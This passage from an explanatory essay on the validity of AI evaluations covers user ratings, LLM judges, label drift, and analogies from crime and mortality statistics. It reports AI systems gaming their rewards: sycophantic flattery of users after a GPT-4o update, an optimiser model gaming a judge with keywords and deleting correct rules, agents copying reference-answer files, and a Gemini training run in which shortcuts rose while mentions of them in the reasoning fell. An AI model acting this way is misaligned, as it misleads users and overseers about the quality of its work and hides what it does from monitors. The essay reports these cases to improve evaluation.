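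Output records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are again proxies. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, starting from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

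### Users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The update did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

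A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so ratings contain information about quality. They become misleading when one version makes users more forgiving of bad answers. Suppose 80% of the old version's answers are good and 70% of the new version's are. Users approve 90% of good answers from either version, but they approve 40% of the old version's bad answers and 70% of the new version's, because the new version's bad answers are flattering. Approval would rise from 80% to 84% while the share of good answers fell by ten points.

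The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so shared a weakness with the new training reward. The expert testers were the only check that worked differently.

It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done harm together, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

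In newer data from Chatbot Arena, the model judges that Chen and colleagues tested predicted users' votes poorly, which suggests that such judges cannot simply replace the votes. Schultzberg compared an offline evaluation with a different kind of user response for 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments. Both were measured precisely, but effects on one were only weakly related to effects on the other. Schultzberg's decision rule sent every change to a live test. Neither result shows whether the users or the offline evaluation came closer to real quality. An evaluator has to decide that based on the purpose of the evaluation, since clicks may be exactly what a publisher wants but a poor guide to whether medical advice is sound.

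### What model judges reward

A judge's bias distorts a ranking only if it helps one system more than another. Evaluators can easily neutralise position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, by showing each pair in both orders. But they can also easily miss it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models, found that judges who gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again often had severe position bias.

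A preference for a style of writing is harder to remove because the style belongs to the system under test. Studies from 2023 reported that judges strongly favoured long answers, but *Reliability without Validity* measured only a tiny effect in all 21 models. Judges still have other weaknesses, which vary with the task. Their rankings changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so a judge that did well on one benchmark may be a poor choice for a different task.

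Judges may also favour related models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may give high marks to clinical text by another GPT model because neither recognises certain errors. But being related does not reliably predict the direction of a judge's bias. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge Gemma 4 31B rated its relative Gemma 3 12B well below a less accurate Qwen model.

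*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how LLM judges failed over several months of production use, mostly in reviewing contracts. The clearest examples of leniency come from code review, where experts had rated the same code. One program kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. The expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional names. Another program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave that 4 as well and described the error handling as defensive. A judge like this would tend to rank a system that writes tidy code with serious faults above one that writes plain, working code.

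In one of Wahi's contract cases, the judge applied the reference label correctly, but the label was wrong. Software was converting human reviewers' feedback into labels. If it didn't find a particular piece of text, it recorded the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required but was labelled compliant. The agent under test correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm. An agent that never checked for tax clauses would have passed, so labels like this one penalise the more careful of two agents.

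### Training on the signal

The signal was also used to change Wahi's agents. Another model, the optimiser, rewrote their instructions to raise their scores. In response to the wrong label, it deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

The optimiser also found weaknesses that nobody had pointed out to it. One judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and weighted certain legal terms heavily. The optimiser instructed the agent to surround every explanation with those terms, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent's accuracy in identifying defects did not change.

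In other runs, agents found files with the reference answers and copied them. They scored 100% on all six affected test suites, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, so the scores could no longer separate strong performance from weak. Wahi noticed because the agents passed a contract case with a faulty reference answer that no agent would give without copying it. These are one engineer's observations of models from a single family, on suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

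Google's October 2026 account of training its Gemini models, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), shows the same process inside a model. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent, while wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone judging the training by that wording alone would have wrongly seen a great success.

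If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training the figures were as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention is the false negative rate of a monitor that looks for admitted shortcuts. An evaluator who compared the two versions by counting admissions would rank the later one as better, although it took about a quarter more shortcuts. Admitted shortcuts fall by only a tenth in this calculation, much less than 61%, so the model presumably also mentioned each shortcut more briefly or talked less about shortcuts it did not take.

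The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google identified shortcuts from features of the solutions, which is also a proxy. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

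Stigma has a partly similar effect in surveys. Some food stamp recipients conceal the benefit from interviewers, so disapproval reduces the number of reports without reducing the number of recipients. That effect was small, however, and respondents aren't retrained after each interview. A training penalty is applied repeatedly, so the false negative rate can keep rising for as long as training lasts. This can happen whether or not the model has anything like embarrassment or a wish to hide, because training makes unpenalised behaviour more common. The shortcuts themselves also became more frequent in Google's run, whereas concealing food stamps doesn't lead a household to collect more of them.

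### Measuring error rates for each system

Some warning signs are easy to check for. A small lead is suspect when the systems write in very different styles, or when only one of them has trained on the signal. A rising score is also suspect when expert testers don't see the improvement in their own use of the system, as happened at OpenAI. A perfect score on a hard test is a reason to look for leaked answers, and Wahi now plants impossible cases to detect cheating.

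Improving the judge's instructions is a less dependable remedy. Wahi's team tuned one judge until it matched 80% of the reference scores on 15 code directories, but the same instructions matched only 52% on the full set of 54. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not help. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score then raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%, which Wahi calls the most effective change. This gain may not hold up elsewhere, because it amounts to five directories out of 54 and a model had supplied most of the reference scores.

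To check the judge's ranking directly, experts can label a random sample of each system's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or which system wrote each answer. With 200 answers from each of the two systems in the first example, the results would look roughly like this.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, according to experts | 120 | 130 |
| Right answers that the judge passed | 114 | 117 |
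| Wrong answers, according to experts | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 24 | 7 |

The judge overrates A by 9 points and underrates B by 3. That 12-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the evaluator can be confident that the raw ranking is unreliable. But the sample is too small to establish the right ranking. Correcting each system's score separately puts B ahead by 5 points, also with a standard error of 3.5. About 390 labels per system would bring B's lead to two standard errors. An evaluator who cannot collect that many should report that the order is undecided.

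Applying one system's error rates to both would save labels, but it can make a wrong ranking worse, as in Fiedler's biology comparison. Error rates measured before training are also unsafe to reuse afterwards. Suppose someone had measured the monitor's false negative rate as 11.2% at the start of Google's run and used it to correct the 80 admissions at the end. The estimate would be 80 / 0.888, or about 90 shortcuts. That would suggest an improvement from 100, when the real figure was about 126. The evaluator needs new expert labels after any training on the signal or anything closely related to it, and should draw them from cases that the training did not use.

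A team that has released many changes can also compare how each one moved its cheap signal with how it affected users. Noise makes this relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, true changes in the evaluation explain 60% of the variation in true user outcomes, but the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the team would see only 24% (0.8 × 0.5 × 60%). A weak historical relationship therefore doesn't prove that the signal is useless, and a team should correct for noise before discarding it.

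Once the team releases or rejects changes on the cheap signal alone, live tests cover only the doubtful cases, and the selective labelling problem returns. Schultzberg recommends live-testing a random fraction of the apparent successes anyway and, if necessary, a fraction of the rejected changes.

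## Keeping reference labels valid over time

Labels that were sound for a comparison may no longer suit it a year later, even if nobody has trained a system on them. Label drift has at least five causes, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | A country elects a new president | Look up the answer again and note the date |
| Someone rewords the criterion | A rubric starts to require sources | Apply both wordings to the same outputs |
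| Recording practice changes | A help desk starts to log minor complaints | Compare the records with a source that did not change |
| The labellers change | A new team of experts takes over | Give the new team old cases without the old labels |
| The model judge changes | A provider withdraws the model | Run the old and new judges on the same saved outputs |

### Answers that expire

SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, includes the question of which country has the most people. Its reference label is China, but the correct answer is now India, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated labels like this in five factual benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program to look up the answers in July 2025. The last column of the table is the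 product of the two before it.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answer can change | Of those, expired | Expired share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Outdated labels lower scores most for models with current knowledge. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost credit for up-to-date answers on 23% of the questions whose answers can change over time, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost credit on 11%. This lowers GPT-4o-mini's score on the whole benchmark by about 4.5 points and Llama's by about 2.1.

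Some of the labels counted as expired may still be correct, because the search program was right only about 90% of the time. The result for the fifth benchmark, BoolQ, is not credible. Jiang and colleagues report that 64% of its changeable answers had expired. But according to their other figures, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched both the label and the current facts on 61% of those questions, so at most 39% can have expired.

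BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. An outdated answer is still correct when judged against the passage, but not when judged against what is true today. Putting a date in the question removes that ambiguity. For example, the answer to "Which country had the most people in 2020?" doesn't change. An evaluator can also ask the model for the date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models this way, and their performance on questions drawn from Wikipedia dropped by an average of 21.7% when the date also had to be right.

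### Criteria that change during grading

People often revise a criterion while they are applying it. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching people grade language model outputs. Teachers do something similar when they update a rubric to cover common mistakes and then regrade the earlier papers. Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria depend on the particular prompt and outputs, so any change to the system can start the drift again, even if longer grading sessions might have settled the participants' criteria.

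Suppose a grader marks 50 answers from system A, decides that answers without a source should fail, and then marks 50 answers from system B. If five of B's otherwise acceptable answers lack a source, B loses ten percentage points under a rule that the grader never applied to A. Shuffling the answers before grading spreads the effect of the rule change over both systems, and regrading the early answers under the new rule removes the inconsistency.

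A revised criterion isn't necessarily better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs. It raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to the quirks of those outputs. An evaluator can check by testing the new wording on outputs that weren't used to revise it.

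Later tools make revision part of grading. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps users identify what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. In *RubricArmor* (2026), one model reviews another's rubric changes by comparing the grades the same answer gets under the old and new criteria. The reviewing model is instructed to reject changes that exclude valid answers, and not to accept a changed verdict alone as proof that a repair works.

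### Recorded crime in England and Wales

A change in how crimes are recorded can easily be mistaken for a change in how many occur. Donnelly's 1999 newspaper report, *Rise in number of crimes*, describes the British Home Secretary celebrating "fewer crimes" just as recorded crimes in England and Wales rose by 12%. The police had adopted new counting rules in April 1998, which covered more offences and put more emphasis on counting one crime per victim. A minister later gave Parliament the totals, which appear in Hansard (2000), the official record of debates.

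| Year to March | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4,545,337 | |
| 1999 | 4,481,817 (estimate) | 5,109,089 |
| 2000 | | 5,301,185 |

Statisticians estimated what the 1999 total would have been under the old rules, so that each year's change could be measured under a single set of rules. Crime fell by 1.4% in the first year, measured under the old rules, and rose by 3.8% in the second, measured under the new ones. Linking the two changes gives 0.986 × 1.038 = 1.023, a rise of 2.3% over two years. Comparing the first and last totals directly would give a rise of 17%.

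The link is reliable only for the series it came from. The new rules raised the national total by 14%, but they raised recorded violence against the person by 118% and recorded robbery by 1%. The effect on the total ranged from 5% in Cleveland to 38% in Dyfed-Powys, a rural part of Wales. If an analyst had adjusted the Dyfed-Powys figures by the national 14%, crime there would have seemed to rise by 20% in the first year, although it fell slightly under the old rules.

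Part of the 1998 change was a reworded criterion. According to Hansard (2004), a national standard adopted in 2002 to make police forces record crime more consistently added an estimated 10% to recorded crime in its first year.

Recording also drifted between these reforms. The Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015) compares police records with a household survey to track the proportion of crimes that the police recorded. The proportion was between 50% and 60% in the 1980s and 1990s, just over 90% in 2003/04, about 70% in 2012/13, and above 80% a year later.

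Audits by the police inspectorate, summarised in HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, also found a large improvement. Forces recorded 66.9% of the violent crimes they should have in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25. Even if the public reported the same number of crimes, that change would raise recorded violence by 40%. Much of the increase may have come early. Calls about violent crime rose by 1% between 2013/14 and 2014/15, while recorded violence rose by 23%, according to figures from the police chiefs' council, the NPCC.

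Researchers can detect this drift because the household survey doesn't depend on what the police record. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* states that the survey's methods have changed little since 1981 and describes it as the best source for long-term trends in the crimes it covers.

But the survey has its own errors. Francis and Walby (2025) point out in *Conflicting trends in violent crime* that the police recorded 2,113,383 violent crimes in 2022/23, more than twice the survey's estimate of 998,038. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the survey's main estimate leaves out stalking and harassment. But Francis and Walby argue that the survey has always underestimated violence, partly because it excludes people in shelters and care homes. Its response rate has also fallen to 42%, so even its trend is open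 to doubt. A stable comparison can show that two sources have diverged, but we need separate evidence to decide which one is right.

### New labellers for old sentences

The labels in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* changed because new people applied the same dictionary to the same sentences. Earlier researchers had corrected the benchmark in 2022. For the new study, three lexicographers reviewed 363 of the benchmark's 4,917 items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants gave answers that differed from the label.

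The lexicographers worked separately and did not see the existing label or the models' choices. However, the screen highlighted meanings that an earlier annotator or a model had favoured, which may have influenced them. A meaning became the label if at least two of the three chose it. This rule changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. It removed 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because all three chose different meanings. In one sentence about "the past week", the label changed from a week starting on a Sunday to any seven consecutive days.

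The researchers then scored the same saved answers against all three sets of labels, using the 4,861 remaining items.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

A different system ranks first under each set of labels. SANDWiCH, a specialised system, falls from first to sixth of the 11 systems compared, although its answers did not change. Most of the labels that were corrected had probably been wrong from the start. These errors mattered less while the best systems scored around 80%, but once systems pass 90%, the remaining label errors are about as common as the systems' own errors.

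The order of the top three is still uncertain. Their differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the selection of items may have favoured GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, so most of the improvement does not depend on the model that chose the items. But GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points and moved from 0.1 points behind Fable 5 to 0.4 ahead.

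More relabelling may not settle the order of the three models, because the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the reviewed items (a kappa of 0.54). When the researchers merged closely related meanings, all three scored 98.6% or 98.7%.

### Running the old and new judges together

Dell and Rambachan warn that companies frequently withdraw proprietary models, which makes measurements that rely on them hard to reproduce. A provider can also change the model behind a service. Evaluators who use a model as a judge should therefore record its exact version and save the outputs it graded, so that a new judge can grade them too.

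Suppose the old judge gave last year's model a score of 70, and the new judge gives the same outputs 74.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 70 | 74 |
| New model | | 76 |

Of the 6-point increase, 2 points come from the new model and 4 from the change of judge. If the old judge is still available, the evaluator should use it to score the new model and fill in the empty cell. A score of 72 would mean that the gain is the same under both judges. A score of 75 would mean that the gain is 5 points under the old judge but 2 under the new one, so the evaluator would need expert labels for both models.

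Using the same outputs also makes the estimate of the shift more precise. Suppose there are 400 outputs, of which the new judge passes 32 that the old one failed and fails 16 that the old one passed. The shift is 4 points, with a standard error of

√[(0.12 − 0.04²) / 400] = 0.017,

or 1.7 points. If each judge had graded a different 400 outputs, it would be about 3.2 points.

US health statisticians used this method when they adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of classifying 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new rules. Dividing the new count by the old one gives a comparability ratio for each cause. The final ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6974, according to the CDC's *Comparability ratio* (2026), so 1,000 such deaths under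 the old rules correspond to about 697 under the new. The count is lower mainly because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness.

In *Massachusetts Deaths 1999*, the unadjusted figures suggest that deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell that year and deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose. The adjusted figures show a slight rise in both.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a ratio of exactly 1, as Anderson and colleagues note, so an evaluator should also count the changed verdicts in each direction. The CDC cautions against applying a national ratio to separate age or racial groups. Similarly, a shift measured on coding tasks may not hold for medical questions.

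### A routine for upkeep

1. Date every label, and store the version of the criterion and the name of the labeller or judge with it. If the answer can change, set a date for looking it up again.
2. Keep an anchor set, a fixed random sample of past outputs. In each period, mix these outputs unmarked into the new work, so that the current labellers and judge label them again without seeing the earlier labels.
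3. Change the criterion, the labellers or the judge one at a time where possible, and run the old and new versions on the same outputs from at least two systems.
4. Publish corrected labels as a new version instead of overwriting the old ones, as the word-sense researchers do, and rescore the saved outputs of earlier systems.
5. Replace part of the anchor set each period, because old cases gradually stop resembling new ones and may end up in training data. Keep enough of the old cases to link one period to the next.

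Suppose a panel flagged 10% of a system's transcripts last year and flags 14% this year. Of the same 200 anchor transcripts, it flagged 20 last year and 26 this year. The panel has therefore become about 3 points stricter, and the system accounts for only about 1 point of the rise. If the panel newly flagged ten anchor transcripts and cleared four, the 3-point shift has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the system's true change could easily be zero.

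The evaluator cannot tell from the anchor set which year's labels were better. This year's panel may be too strict, or it may be catching misbehaviour that last year's panel missed, much as the police began to record crimes they had previously left out. To find out, the evaluator can ask experts outside both panels to review the 14 transcripts whose labels changed.
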